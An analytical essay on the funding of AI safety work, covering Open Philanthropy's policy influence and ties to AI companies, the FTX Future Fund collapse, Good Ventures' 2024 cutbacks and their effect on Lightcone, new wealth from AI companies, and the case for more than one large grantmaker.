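In October 2023, Politico published the best-known criticism of Open Philanthropy, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. It reported that Open Philanthropy was funding, through Horizon, the salaries of more than a dozen fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Three senators leading work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted to require licenses for companies building advanced AI, also had one, who had come directly from OpenAI.

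Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Politico that the network's attention to human extinction would distract lawmakers from harms AI was already causing, such as bias and misinformation. She also thought licenses would protect the large companies that could afford them. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University professor who helped write the White House's AI Bill of Rights, feared that Congress would act on AI once and then lose interest. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, objected to the arrangement itself, saying that fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has an interest.

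Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, replied that the funder did not actively take part in selecting, training or placing fellows, and that many of its policy grantees did not share its concern about catastrophe. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, said the program did not promote any particular policy or screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risks. Both pointed out that other organizations, including the American Association for the Advancement of Science, also pay for congressional fellows.

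The denial about screening is a little too strong. As late as August 2022, Open Philanthropy said in a document that the program would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. In the same document, it promised ideological diversity and said candidates did not need any particular worldview. This suggests a mild preference, which could still have influenced who applied.

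The evidence that fellows changed legislation is weaker. Politico showed that they attended a closed Senate forum and that the program expected some of them to draft bills, but it did not trace any bill's provisions to a fellow. Blumenthal's office said he made his own decisions. Politico's headline overstates its evidence, although fellows' ordinary advice to their offices would leave few traces.

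Politico also examined the RAND Corporation, a large think tank that Matheny had gone on to lead. In April 2023, Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million for work on AI risks. The same month, RAND researcher Jeff Alstott circulated a detailed licensing proposal, which he said he had already shared with about 40 congressional staffers. RAND denied that the money affected its recommendations. The timing is weak evidence against that denial, because Alstott was already a well-known effective altruist and had worked with Matheny in the White House. He probably believed in licensing before the grant. The money more likely went to people who already agreed with Open Philanthropy and gave them the staff and standing to be heard.

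This can still crowd out other views. Raji said that the loose alliance of civil rights and consumer groups worried about existing AI systems could not match the money and coordination behind Open Philanthropy's network. The same month, *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) reported that several well-funded AI policy groups had recently started in Washington, most of them with links to effective altruism. The number of these groups is stronger evidence than any one fellow's story.

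### Ties to AI companies

The personal ties that Open Philanthropy disclosed in 2017 later extended to a second company. Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI after 2020 and helped found Anthropic, a competitor. By October 2023, Daniela Amodei, who was married to Karnofsky, was Anthropic's president. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's AI policy grants, sat on Anthropic's board, and Matheny was a member of a trust that helps oversee the company. Moskovitz had taken part in a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021.

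Levine told Politico that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic, and said it was misguided to think money motivated the funder or its grantees. He also said that rules for the most advanced systems would burden Anthropic and OpenAI while sparing smaller developers. OpenAI's Altman urged Congress to require licenses, while Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, opposed them because they looked like "picking winners".

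Moskovitz promised to put any return on his Anthropic investment back into philanthropy, which answers the suspicion that he wanted to get richer. But his foundation would have more to give away if Anthropic did well, so it still has an interest in the company's success. The pledge also doesn't address personal ties. A marriage or an old friendship could make an officer reluctant to fund a campaign against the company, even if nobody stood to gain financially.

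Levine also described the 2017 grant to OpenAI as support for AI safety work. Safety was the reason for the grant, but the money was general support for an organization that mostly did other research.

The ties had benefits. Safety researchers needed access to the most advanced models, and only companies had them. The heads of leading AI companies signed a 2023 statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war, and their signatures brought it worldwide attention. The Center for AI Safety, which organized the statement, had received $5.2 million from Open Philanthropy late in 2022. If Open Philanthropy had been hostile to the industry, its grantee might not have been able to collect those signatures.

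### A shared outlook

In a 2024 paper, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, most of them at Princeton, studied the "epistemic culture" of AI safety, meaning the ways its members decide what to believe. They looked at how this happens in web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, safety research, and prize competitions. According to a Princeton CITP summary of the research, they concluded that building the community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other. A student might join a reading group, get career advice from people in the movement, and then publish research on the forum where the student first read about the subject. Members who took jobs in technology companies, universities and policy organizations brought the community's ideas with them.

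*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes the study as an ethnography that found close networks, shared jargon and heavy reliance on trust and reputation. These habits risk creating a monoculture, in which everyone makes the same mistake. The paper's remedy is written rules, such as requiring researchers to share their materials publicly so that outsiders can check their claims.

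A study like this can show how a shared outlook spreads, but not how much of that spread a particular funder caused. Before Open Philanthropy began funding the field, members of MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute had debated these ideas on mailing lists for more than a decade, and Yudkowsky's essays had given many of them a common vocabulary. Open Philanthropy paid for many more people to learn it. It intended something like this, writing in 2017 that much of its work aimed to build "a general field and culture" able to respond to many possible futures.

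Open Philanthropy supported some disagreement within that culture. It gave money to MIRI, whose research it doubted and whose pessimism it did not share, and to OpenAI, which many people at MIRI considered dangerous. But a researcher who thought the whole worry about superintelligent AI was mistaken had much less reason to apply. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, published by the AI news site Transformer, adds that researchers who built their own institutions escaped some of academia's faults but may have lost some of its strengths. One of those strengths is that university researchers can often get money from funders who disagree with each other.

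### Whether the field would have existed anyway

Defenders of Open Philanthropy argue that for years almost nobody else wanted to pay for this work. Governments and ordinary foundations thought the risks were remote, and young researchers could not count on a career in the subject. When the release of ChatGPT led politicians to ask about the dangers of AI, they could turn to people who had studied the question for years, many of them with Open Philanthropy's funding. Campos and Schiff, who criticize the field's narrowness, say it is difficult to overstate the importance of the funding.

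Some of the field would have existed without Open Philanthropy. MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute, OpenAI and the Future of Life Institute all began without it, and AI companies would have needed some safety research to make their products usable. More donors would also have started giving after 2022. But CSET, Horizon and much of the training for new researchers would probably have started later or stayed much smaller, and funders could not have quickly made up for those years of preparation in 2023.

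This defense supports having a large funder early, but it does not show that the same funder had to make so many of the choices for eight years. A second funder of similar size might have backed the groups that Open Philanthropy passed over. No such funder appeared before 2022, though, and Open Philanthropy could hardly have created an independent rival to itself.

### What changed after 2023

Open Philanthropy now also directs money from donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna. It directed more than $200 million from them in 2025, across all its causes, and changed its name partly to make clear that it worked for many donors. In 2024, Good Ventures limited what it would fund. Tuna describes the AI program's present aims as finding out what advanced systems can do, developing technical and policy safeguards, and training people. The first aim includes funding journalism that informs the public,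 but mass campaigning is still not among the aims she lists.

Some people in the field now regret not building a broad coalition earlier. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that the movement raised the alarm before it had a coalition that could turn people's fear and anger into political action. Protest groups such as PauseAI have since become more visible, but they are trying to build that coalition in a hurry.

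Attacks on Open Philanthropy's grantees have also continued. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* repeated much of Politico's complaint about Horizon for a conservative readership. It added that Good Ventures had given Horizon $11.8 million in 2023. That partly answers Politico's question, which Zwetsloot had left open, about how much of Horizon's money still came from its first funder.

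Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a summary of tax filings, records $30.1 million in grants to Horizon between 2022 and 2024, of which Good Ventures gave 39%. Another $14 million of that total came through the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which manage money for donors who need not be named in the filings. Depending on how much of the $14 million came from Moskovitz and Tuna, their share was between 39%, which would mean Horizon had become fairly independent of them, and about 86%.

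## Two sudden losses of AI safety money: FTX in 2022 and Good Ventures in 2024

Open Philanthropy was uneasy about supplying so much of its AI safety grantees' income. For a few months in 2022, a second large funder, the FTX Future Fund, seemed to be solving that problem, but it collapsed before the end of the year. In 2024, Good Ventures, which supplied most of Open Philanthropy's money, stopped funding several kinds of work.

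When a funder drops a grantee, outsiders often can't tell whether the grantee's later troubles come from losing the money or from whatever made the funder leave. FTX's grantees lost their funding because the company failed, and Good Ventures said it was not judging the work it dropped. The grantees' later troubles are therefore unusually good evidence of how much they had depended on one funder.

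### A hundred grantmakers and one source of cash

The FTX Future Fund launched in February 2022 as part of the charitable arm of FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange. It planned to give away at least $100 million in its first year, and possibly $1 billion, according to Fortune (2022). By September 1 it had awarded $160 million, most of it to causes other than AI safety, such as preventing pandemics and supporting effective altruism groups. Open Philanthropy had taken eight years to give about twice that total to AI safety. The Future Fund's AI grants included $1.25 million for the Alignment Research Center, a safety nonprofit, and $1.5 million for Cornell University, according to *How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI*.

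The fund wanted to find projects that a central staff would miss. *Announcing the Future Fund's regranting program* describes how it gave 21 part-time grantmakers, called regrantors, budgets of $250,000 to a few million dollars each to spend as they saw fit. By April there were more than a hundred. The staff checked their choices mainly for possible harm and conflicts of interest, and usually answered within 72 hours. The fund also held an open call, which drew more than 1,700 applications in three weeks. Its figures up to mid-June show who picked the grants:

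| Who picked | All grants | All money | AI grants | AI money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regrantors | 168 | $31 million | 60 | $11 million |
| Staff, from the open call | 69 | $27 million | 15 | $5 million |
| Staff, on their own initiative | 25 | $73 million | 1 | $5 million |

Regrantors chose almost two-thirds of the grants, but these made up less than a quarter of the money. In AI, their choices made up about four-fifths of the grants and half of the money, so this part of the program came close to the spread betting that Teles and Schmitt had recommended. But the fund did not publish the regrantors' names, so people without connections in these circles would have had trouble finding one to ask.

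The regrantors also all depended on Sam Bankman-Fried's fortune. Blockworks' *FTX Launches Philanthropic Fund With Plans To Deploy at Least $100M* notes that he was the foundation's main source of money. A hundred regrantors with equal budgets would have a Herfindahl index, a measure of concentration, of 100 if each counts as a funder and 10,000 if only Bankman-Fried does. Counting the regrantors is more useful for judging which ideas could get money, but counting only Bankman-Fried is more useful for judging whether a grantee's next payment would arrive.

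### Unpaid promises and demands for repayment

In November 2022, the news site CoinDesk reported on the ties between FTX and a trading firm that Bankman-Fried also owned. Customers rushed to withdraw their money, but FTX had already spent, invested, given away or promised much of it, and the exchange filed for bankruptcy. The Future Fund's staff, including Beckstead and Aschenbrenner, resigned. In their resignation letter, they apologized to grantees and said the fund would probably be unable to honor many of its commitments.

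Grantees who had already been paid also risked losing the money, since a bankrupt company's estate can try to recover gifts to repay creditors. In *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment*, Howcroft (2023) found university researchers who never got promised money, and others who were trying to return grants before anyone ordered them to. Korbinian Kettnaker, a doctoral student at Cambridge, had to drop out, according to PYMNTS's *FTX Collapse Robs Researchers of Funding*.

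ProPublica, the news organization, also lost a promised grant, but it had a much easier time because, unlike the other grantee, it had other income. Building a Stronger Future, a Bankman-Fried family foundation, put on hold the payments ProPublica had been expecting in 2023 and 2024. ProPublica's leaders told employees that the work would continue with other resources, Fortune reported. These individual cases are not enough to establish what share of the fund's several hundred projects closed.

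No new donor of similar size replaced FTX. Dustin Moskovitz of Good Ventures later wrote that with FTX around "it felt like plurality was happening", and that he became fixated on the lack of other donors after it was gone.

### What the FTX grant cost Lightcone

The best-documented case is Lightcone Infrastructure, a small nonprofit in Berkeley. It runs LessWrong, an online forum where much of the debate about AI safety takes place, and Lighthaven, a conference campus. Its head, Oliver Habryka, had accepted FTX money despite serious doubts about Bankman-Fried. In a comment on the letter from Beckstead and colleagues, he said he had warned many people that Bankman-Fried had a reputation for dishonesty. He took the money partly because it left other funders with more to spend elsewhere, and partly because he expected it to give Lightcone more freedom than their money would. But he chose a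 different lender for a property purchase to avoid a long involvement with FTX.

Habryka (2024) explains in *The Lightcone is nothing without its people* that FTX never paid for Lighthaven directly but had encouraged Lightcone to expand aggressively. Lightcone bought a hotel for $16.5 million, spent about $6 million renovating it, and owed $1 million a year in interest. After FTX collapsed, Lightcone still had to cover the costs of a plan made when money was much easier to get.

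The FTX estate then sued Lightcone. Lightcone settled for $1.7 million, about half of what the Future Fund had given it, and spent another 15% of the grant on lawyers. These figures imply a grant of about $3.4 million, of which Lightcone kept about $1.2 million. The case took most of Habryka's energy for a year. Lightcone also postponed a plan for a new research institute, because an organization facing a lawsuit was poorly suited to host one.

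Jaan Tallinn, a wealthy AI safety donor, paid for the settlement together with the organization behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, through which he makes many of his grants. The payment was partly an advance, because Tallinn expected to withhold half of any future grants to Lightcone until he had withheld $1.29 million. His help probably saved Lightcone, but it also meant that the FTX grant would reduce Lightcone's income for years.

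### What Good Ventures stopped funding

In 2024, Good Ventures announced that it was leaving a handful of "sub-causes", which made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking and less than 10% of any one program. It also said that, by default, it would not enter new causes in the near term. Berger (2024) put Open Philanthropy's annual giving at more than $750 million, so the cuts were probably less than $40 million a year.

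The announcement did not list the areas, which made it harder for other donors to step in. Open Philanthropy named only one, research on whether AI systems could deserve moral consideration, which its staff had hoped to start funding. People who worked in animal welfare said Good Ventures was also ending its funding for work on wild animals and on invertebrates, such as farmed shrimp and insects. Habryka added "rationality community building", which covers much of what Lightcone does for the people around LessWrong. In October 2025, Open Philanthropy said Good Ventures would consider AI welfare and a wider range of right-of-center AI policy work, which suggests that it had been restricting that policy work as well.

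Much of the withdrawal had little to do with AI safety. Rethink Priorities, a research organization, lost its main support for work on farmed invertebrates and wild animals. *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures* reports that another foundation, the Navigation Fund, agreed to support the insect work through 2026, but that the other projects had no secure funding. It also gives a speculative estimate that Rethink Priorities lost significant money for research on AI sentience.

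### Habryka's account and the donor's

Good Ventures said it had expanded too fast and taken on too much. Every new cause required its leaders' time and energy, and they wanted to concentrate on strategies they felt "more bought in" to. It emphasized that it had made the decision itself, not Open Philanthropy's staff. It admitted that it was probably leaving good opportunities behind and hoped other donors would fund them.

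Habryka did not believe time was the real constraint. In an online discussion of the announcement, he called "limited capacity" a euphemism and guessed that Moskovitz and Tuna either didn't value some of the work or were worried about their reputations. He later wrote that most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety staff still thought LessWrong was well worth funding but could not recommend grants that might embarrass Moskovitz.

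Moskovitz replied that he thought the areas were all valuable, at least in expectation, and at first called the guess about reputation "basically right". He withdrew that when readers took him to mean only bad publicity, which he considered an "unnecessarily narrow mental frame". He said grants also used up his attention, energy and political influence, and he did not want to see "somebody I personally loathe getting platformed" and then find out that he had paid for it. But after years of thinking about insect welfare, he was still not convinced that it was a better use of money than helping chickens, cows or pigs.

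Moskovitz gave an example from San Francisco of why a donor might worry. In 2019, he and Tuna made a grant to a group that later supported the city's controversial district attorney, Chesa Boudin, in work unrelated to the grant. Many residents blamed Moskovitz for backing Boudin, whom he had not voted for, and a public clarification helped only a little.

Readers suggested that Good Ventures could give a large sum to an independent grantmaker and disclaim responsibility for its choices. Moskovitz had once proposed this himself, but his team told him that critics would hold him responsible anyway. If his team was right, a donor who spreads bets across a hundred regrantors will have to answer for the worst of their grants, a drawback that Teles and Schmitt's argument leaves out.

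The two accounts differ less on the facts than the tone of the exchange suggests. Both men said that reputation had played some part, and neither said that Open Philanthropy's staff had found Lightcone's work poor. In 2020, Open Philanthropy surveyed people doing useful work in its priority areas about what had helped them get there. By its estimate, LessWrong came second of the five organizations in the published results, at $46 per unit of impact, compared with $88 for 80,000 Hours, a well-known career advice group. The survey was four years old by then and did not measure damage to reputation, but it makes it less likely that the staff had lost confidence in Lightcone's work.

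But Moskovitz wrote that he did not trust Open Philanthropy's judgment enough either, because he had disliked the results of too many grants. He and Tuna had left most decisions to professionals for a decade, but a grantee that had satisfied them could still lose its funding if the two donors changed their minds.

Moskovitz and Tuna were entitled to leave, since nobody is owed a grant and they had given far more to these causes than anyone else. Habryka is also a partisan source, because he had lost money in the decision and thought their giving as a whole was "quite bad for the world". It is fairer to criticize how they left. Berger apologized to grantees for the "negative surprise". One reader compared the exits to mass layoffs, which call for more notice than a single dismissal because everyone is looking for a new job at once. Groups in the same small field would likewise all be approaching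 the same few donors.

Both sides wanted more of those donors. Berger called the reliance on one funder a "structural risk", especially in the part of the portfolio that includes AI. Habryka said that Open Philanthropy had worsened this reliance by discouraging him from building Lightspeed Grants, a program meant to help new donors find projects. Another reader doubted that the program would have diversified funding if Open Philanthropy had paid for it, since Tallinn was already available to fund it. Moskovitz said he was sorry if his staff had dissuaded Habryka, and accepted "a good deal of responsibility" for the lost time. Open Philanthropy began working with other donors on a larger scale in 2024, according to its own *Our progress in 2024 and plans for 2025*.

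### How Lightcone survived

By late 2024, Lightcone had lost two of its three large funders, though it had seemed better protected than a group with only one. The Future Fund no longer existed, and Good Ventures would not accept recommendations to fund Lightcone. Tallinn's side remained, but with half of its future grants held back. Habryka treats the three as roughly equal and estimates that Lightcone had kept a sixth of its 2022 funding, though he calls this figure extremely rough.

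Lightcone's close ties to other funders also made it harder to ask them for money. About half of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant recommenders usually had to recuse themselves from decisions about Lightcone, often because they were friends with its staff. Lightcone had never applied to the Long-Term Future Fund, another regranting organization, because Habryka helped run that fund.

Lightcone cut its spending from $8 million a year to $3 million, though the higher figure may include some of the renovation. Two cryptocurrency entrepreneurs, Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb, gave $1 million each in 2023. For six to eight months in 2024, Lightcone paid its staff half their normal salaries on average. Habryka gave up all of his and donated about $300,000 to Lightcone. At the end of that year, when Lightcone had about $200,000 in the bank, he publicly asked LessWrong's readers and other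 supporters for $3 million.

Lightcone's appeal raised almost exactly the $3.1 million in donations it needed to cover its 2025 costs. Lighthaven's income from events rose from about $1.8 million in 2024 to $3.2 million in 2025, which nearly covered the campus's costs, including that year's interest. For 2026, Lightcone asked for another $2 million and warned that with less than $1.4 million it would probably shut down and sell Lighthaven. By June 2026, Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser* showed $1,457,155, slightly above that threshold, though the total may not include gifts made by other routes.

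LessWrong stayed open, but Lightcone gave up some plans. Habryka stopped most of his work on Lightspeed Grants, even though he still thought the program was a good idea. He stopped in large part because Open Philanthropy had ended its support for everything Lightcone did apart from LessWrong.

Most AI safety groups would have found it harder to survive this way. Lightcone had a campus to rent out, a website with millions of visits a year, and rich admirers. Around the time of Lightcone's appeal, one of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommenders estimated that Good Ventures supplied more than half of all philanthropic money for AI safety, and often 80% of the funding of the groups it supported. Groups that Good Ventures would not fund could reach only about a quarter of the available money, and their proposals had to be 1.5 to 3 times as good to get it. Partly to fill such gaps, the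 Survival and Flourishing Fund gave out more than $19 million in that round, up from the $5 million to $15 million it had planned.

### Fear of losing money

Nearly all the evidence that people in AI safety avoid certain topics or criticisms to protect their funding is testimony. Moskovitz conceded that "there is empirically a chilling effect from my decisions", which he said he had not intended, but he was talking about Open Philanthropy's own staff and relying on Habryka's impression of how they felt. An adviser to large donors recalls strategy meetings where organizations asked what Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy's current name) would think of an idea. The adviser runs a small fund and wants the field to have more large funders, but the anecdote is consistent with what Packard's report found among climate grantees.

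Habryka also said that nearly everyone who told him their concerns about Bankman-Fried was visibly afraid of retribution. They feared the man as well as the loss of his money, so this is weaker evidence about the effects of funding. But it suggests that fear can keep a funder's other grantees from learning something they need to know.

A few days after FTX collapsed, however, a MIRI employee wrote that the institute had often criticized Open Philanthropy, by far its largest funder ever, apparently without hurting its chances of more funding. Open Philanthropy's grants to MIRI had grown despite their disagreements, but this was before Good Ventures began ruling out funding for whole areas.

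The rules Habryka describes would make grantees cautious even if nobody threatened them. He says that Good Ventures will not fund a group that does almost any rationality community building, even as a small part of its work, and that the exact limits are unclear. Suppose a group with a $1 million grant from Good Ventures wants to spend $50,000 on a workshop for LessWrong readers. If its director sees a 10% chance that the workshop would cost the group its grant, the expected loss is $100,000, twice the price of the workshop. The director will probably cancel it, and Good Ventures will never know it was planned.

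## New AI wealth and the argument for more than one large grantmaker

Two years after Good Ventures narrowed its giving, AI safety groups can apply for more money than ever, and people who own shares in AI companies may soon add much more. These new donors have to decide whether to give through Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) or fund grantmakers who might disagree with it.

### Who was giving by 2026

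Coefficient Giving directed more than $1 billion to all its causes in 2025, over 50% more than the year before, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). About a fifth of the money came from donors other than Good Ventures, and roughly a third went to AI safety. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports $351 million for technical research, security and building the field in 2025, up from $168 million in 2024. Coefficient expected to commit more than $1 billion to this work in 2026, and it committed $352 million in August alone.

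Rough estimates from mid-2026 allow a comparison with other AI safety funders. Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy donors and runs its own funds. Macroscopic Ventures is a Swiss nonprofit, Schmidt Sciences belongs to Eric and Wendy Schmidt, and Manifund is an online platform where anyone can see the grants.

| Funder | AI safety grants in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
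| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |
| Manifund | $6 million | $6 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $20 million |

Some of these figures are very rough. Longview's 2026 figure assumes that the second half of the year will match the first, and the OpenAI Foundation's is a guess at how much of a $1 billion plan for several causes will go to AI safety. Coefficient's $400 million is the sum of its published grants and excludes any unpublished ones. Money that one funder passes to another may be counted twice. Longview puts its own 2025 total at "over $50 million", which includes work on nuclear weapons.

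Coefficient's share of the table's total falls from 74% in 2025 to an expected 56% in 2026. People who worry about concentration often say that Coefficient gives at least ten times as much as almost any other AI safety funder. In 2025, this was true of every other funder in the table except Longview, which gave about a seventh as much as Coefficient. The claim was out of date by 2026, when Coefficient expected to give about three times as much as Longview and four times as much as the OpenAI Foundation.

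But a large grantee would still struggle to replace Coefficient's funding. In 2026, Coefficient approved $160 million for Resolution, a new research organization led by Geoffrey Irving. That is more than all the other funders in the table combined gave in 2025. Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of AI systems that might resist, is due to get more than $70 million over two years, or about as much per year as the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave in total in 2025.

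### Fortunes that may become grants

In November 2026, Anthropic sold shares to the public at a price that valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, describes three ways this could produce charitable money. The values below use the closing price of $87.64 on November 23:

| Source | Approximate value | What could delay or reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion | Anthropic has set no timetable for spending it |
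| Employees' pledged shares and the company's match | $70 billion | Most holders cannot sell for up to 180 days |
| The seven founders' pledges | $118 billion | The pledges are not binding, and the founders may have to wait a year to sell |

The Public Benefit Fund may add little to AI safety. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that Anthropic plans to keep its safety research inside the company and use the fund for other giving, possibly including help for workers affected by AI.

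The employees are a more likely source. If they gave a tenth of their $70 billion to AI safety over ten years, the field would get $700 million a year, twice what Coefficient reported for 2025. But they may give slowly, because many will put their shares into donor-advised funds, accounts that offer an immediate tax deduction but have no deadline for giving the money to charities.

The seven founders' pledges were worth an average of about $16 billion each at the offering price. A comparison in Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* from early 2026 implies that Dustin Moskovitz's whole fortune was about $10 billion. Any one of the seven could therefore pay for a grantmaker as large as Coefficient. But based on Fortune's (2026) estimate of the founders' wealth in January, the pledges would then have been worth only about $21 billion together.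 They grew fivefold in ten months and could also shrink quickly. David Callahan, the editor of Inside Philanthropy, told Transformer that very rich people tend to give modestly or not at all in the early years, partly because they are busy.

OpenAI's wealth is already in a nonprofit. The OpenAI Foundation held about $167 billion in shares and rights to shares at the end of 2025, which made it the largest American charity by assets, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). It gave away only about $41 million that year. IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese news report, says it then approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million. The foundation's three main programs also cover disease research, and AI safety is part of just one of them. OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026)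 announces $50 million for 163 local nonprofits, such as arts groups and newsrooms. Still, 1% of the foundation's assets would exceed what Coefficient planned to spend on AI in 2026.

A grantee funded by several of these donors may be less safe than it looks. Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit they have not named in 2025. If Anthropic's share price collapsed, the founders, the employees and that nonprofit would all have less to give at the same time. The FTX Future Fund's hundred regrantors similarly depended on a single source of wealth.

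### Coefficient's appeal for other funders

Coefficient Giving had called for more AI safety funders a year before the Anthropic offering. Its *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) admits that much of the field's money comes from Coefficient and asks other donors to correct its blind spots. For example, Coefficient was slow to see that better AI models had made technical safety research more productive, and was glad that a smaller fund, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, had already been paying for some of it. Coefficient then increased its own technical grants from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025.

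Other donors can also support groups that Good Ventures won't fund or shouldn't fund alone. A conservative policy group has more influence in Washington if its donors are recognizably conservative, and a group working on European law benefits from European donors. Many of Coefficient's best grantees also want less than half of their money to come from any one source. Suppose a group will take no more than half its budget from Good Ventures and has raised $600,000 elsewhere. It can accept only $600,000 from Good Ventures, even if Good Ventures would give $2 million. Each extra dollar from another donor lets it accept one more from Good Ventures. If the group's limit were a third, each outside dollar would let it accept only 50 cents more.

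For these reasons, Coefficient says it can usually point outside donors to grants that do two to five times as much good per dollar as the last grants Good Ventures makes in AI safety. Outsiders cannot check this estimate, but it is plausible, because if Good Ventures refuses to fund a whole area, even the best proposals there will still need funding. The advantage should shrink as new donors fund the best proposals.

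Coefficient also offers to advise the donors it is seeking. In October 2025, it was advising more than 20 donors who gave significant amounts to AI safety. A donor who follows its recommendations can support grantees that Good Ventures refuses to fund, but does much less to correct Coefficient's own mistakes.

### A market with one buyer

In July 2026, an adviser to wealthy donors made a fuller argument for a second large grantmaker. The adviser would prefer two Coefficients of the present size to one twice as large. The adviser compares the field to a monopsony, a market with only one buyer, and says the best test of concentration is whether anyone else could become a grantee's main funder if the current one left. The adviser also runs a small fund and acknowledges that they could gain from donors looking beyond Coefficient.

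Like a single buyer in a market, Coefficient has the power to decide what is worth producing. Groups design projects they think it will fund, and smaller donors often follow its assessments. A single buyer can also pay suppliers less than they would get in a competitive market, because they have nobody else to sell to. But Coefficient makes no profit by underpaying grantees, and has been encouraging them to budget for higher salaries.

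The adviser adds that no one organization suits every kind of grant. A $100 million grant needs a long investigation, while a $100,000 grant to start a project needs a quick decision and more tolerance for failure. The adviser also doubts that a large grantmaker can more than double its giving in a year, so money given to Coefficient might sit unspent. Coefficient's AI program seems to have exceeded that limit, since $1 billion would be nearly three times its 2025 total. But it grew partly by making larger grants, and it had made most of its grants of over $20 million for AI and other catastrophic risks in 2026. A funder that grows this way may have less time for small applicants, which supports the adviser's first point.

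Defenders of a single large grantmaker reply that experienced staff are scarcer than money. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a May 2026 recruiting appeal by a Coefficient grantmaker, estimates that a new hire would move more than $30 million in the first year. When Coefficient hires one person fewer, that money usually goes unspent for another year. A rival foundation might hire Coefficient's staff away, or hire beginners who make worse decisions. Tuna told Stanford PACS that many donors don't want to build a foundation and develop a strategy from scratch when they could use an existing staff.

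A reader of the recruiting appeal doubted that a shortage of staff could be the whole problem, and named five well-known groups that could each make good use of another $10 million. Coefficient didn't discuss the five, but gave several reasons why a good group might still lack money. The group might be trying to diversify its funders, or its extra work might do too little good per dollar. Coefficient might also have no time to look at the group again, or the group might be waiting in a queue. The last two problems come from one organization's workload, so another funder with its own staff could help with them.

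Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, does not want the organization to direct the whole field. In the 2025 letter, he warns against the "strategic funder" trap of thinking that the funder has all the answers and treating grantees "almost like subcontractors". Paul Brest had approvingly made a similar comparison when describing how Hewlett divided up its campaign against diesel pollution. Berger says Coefficient has no single theory of change for AI and is backing a range of approaches.

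Coefficient's staff are putting more effort into creating new organizations, which gives Coefficient more say over strategy than choosing among proposals would. Independent funders become more important as Coefficient creates more organizations.

### The unilateralist's curse

The most serious objection to having more funders is that a harmful project gets more chances to be funded. If five funders can each pay for a project alone, it goes ahead if just one of them likes it, even if the other four think it is dangerous. This problem is known as the unilateralist's curse. In AI safety, a well-meant grant could pay for research that makes dangerous systems arrive sooner.

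Suppose each funder has a 10% chance of wrongly backing a harmful project and a 30% chance of wrongly rejecting a good one, and they all judge independently:

| Funders who can each act alone | Chance that a harmful project gets money | Chance that a good project gets none |
|---|---|---|
| One | 10% | 30% |
| Two | 19% | 9% |
| Five | 41% | 0.24% |

The value of extra funders depends on how many proposals are harmful and how much damage they do. If 95 out of 100 proposals are good and five are harmful, adding a second funder means that about 20 more good projects and 0.45 more harmful ones get funded on average. That is worthwhile unless a harmful project does more than 44 times as much damage as a good project does good.

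Going from two funders to five gets only about eight more good projects funded, along with 1.1 more harmful ones, which lowers the break-even point to about 7.6 times. Adding another five funders would get almost no more good projects funded. The case for a second funder is therefore much stronger than the case for a sixth. But somebody who thinks a single bad grant could help cause a catastrophe might reject even a second funder.

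These calculations assume independent judgment, which is unlikely in a small field. If the five funders reach the same verdict on 80% of proposals because they have similar training and read the same research, and judge the rest independently, a harmful project's chance of getting money falls from 41% to 16%, but a good project's chance of getting nothing rises from 0.24% to 24%. Five funders like these would differ only a little from one. In this model, shared views shrink the benefit and the danger of having five funders by the same proportion, so the break-even points stay the same. But five offices still cost as much to run, so the case for having them gets weaker.

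AI safety funding shows signs of such overlap. By May 2026, Coefficient was advising dozens of other funders, and many of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's latest grantees had already received money from Coefficient. New foundations might also hire from the same circles. The donor adviser thinks they could recruit from other groups, such as the roughly 260,000 aid professionals who recently lost their jobs.

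Relying on one large funder does not prevent harmful grants either. Critics of Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017 think it did serious harm, and no funder of similar size existed to argue against it.

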